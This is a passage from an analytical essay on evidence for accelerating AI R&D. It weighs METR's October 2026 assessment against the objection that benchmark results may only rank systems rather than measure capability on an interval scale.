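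The main evidence for that period is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that the pace was roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

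That interval excludes a constant pace, and METR had far more access than outside analysts have. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Recent acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is poorly known.

### A scale that may only rank systems

Lewis's objection that test results may do no more than rank systems matters most for claims about acceleration. Such claims need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each unit means the same amount everywhere. If the results give only a ranking, any rescaling of the axis that keeps the order is equally legitimate, and some rescalings turn acceleration into deceleration.

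Suppose three systems, released a year apart, have thresholds of 1, 4 and 32 hours. The threshold doubles twice in the first year and three times in the second, so growth accelerates on METR's chart. But if each doubling up to 4 hours takes one unit of extra ability and each doubling beyond that takes half a unit, ability rises by 2 units in the first year and 1.5 in the second, so its growth slows. Nguyen and Fithian found a bend of this kind in the relationship between task length and required ability between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody has enough data to exclude one beyond 30 hours.

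Some claims about trends can be made without a scale of capability. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so 12 hours is 180 times 4 minutes however capability is defined. A doubling time describes how fast the length of tasks that systems can complete has grown. It becomes a claim about capability only if we also assume that each doubling is an equal improvement.

Ability scores in item response theory also do more than rank systems, because each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. METR's published thresholds closely track these scores, so a steeper line on its chart means the odds of success on its tasks are rising faster. This answers part of the objection, but it relies on the logistic curve. Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would change the small gaps between systems more than the broad trend.

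Lewis's stronger point is that people tend to build benchmarks that separate current systems from one another, and replace those benchmarks once they saturate. The time horizon and Epoch AI's index could therefore both show acceleration in 2024 because of how their tasks were chosen, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks. METR's change of task suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time for systems since 2023 by a fifth, which shows that the choice of tasks can have an effect this large.
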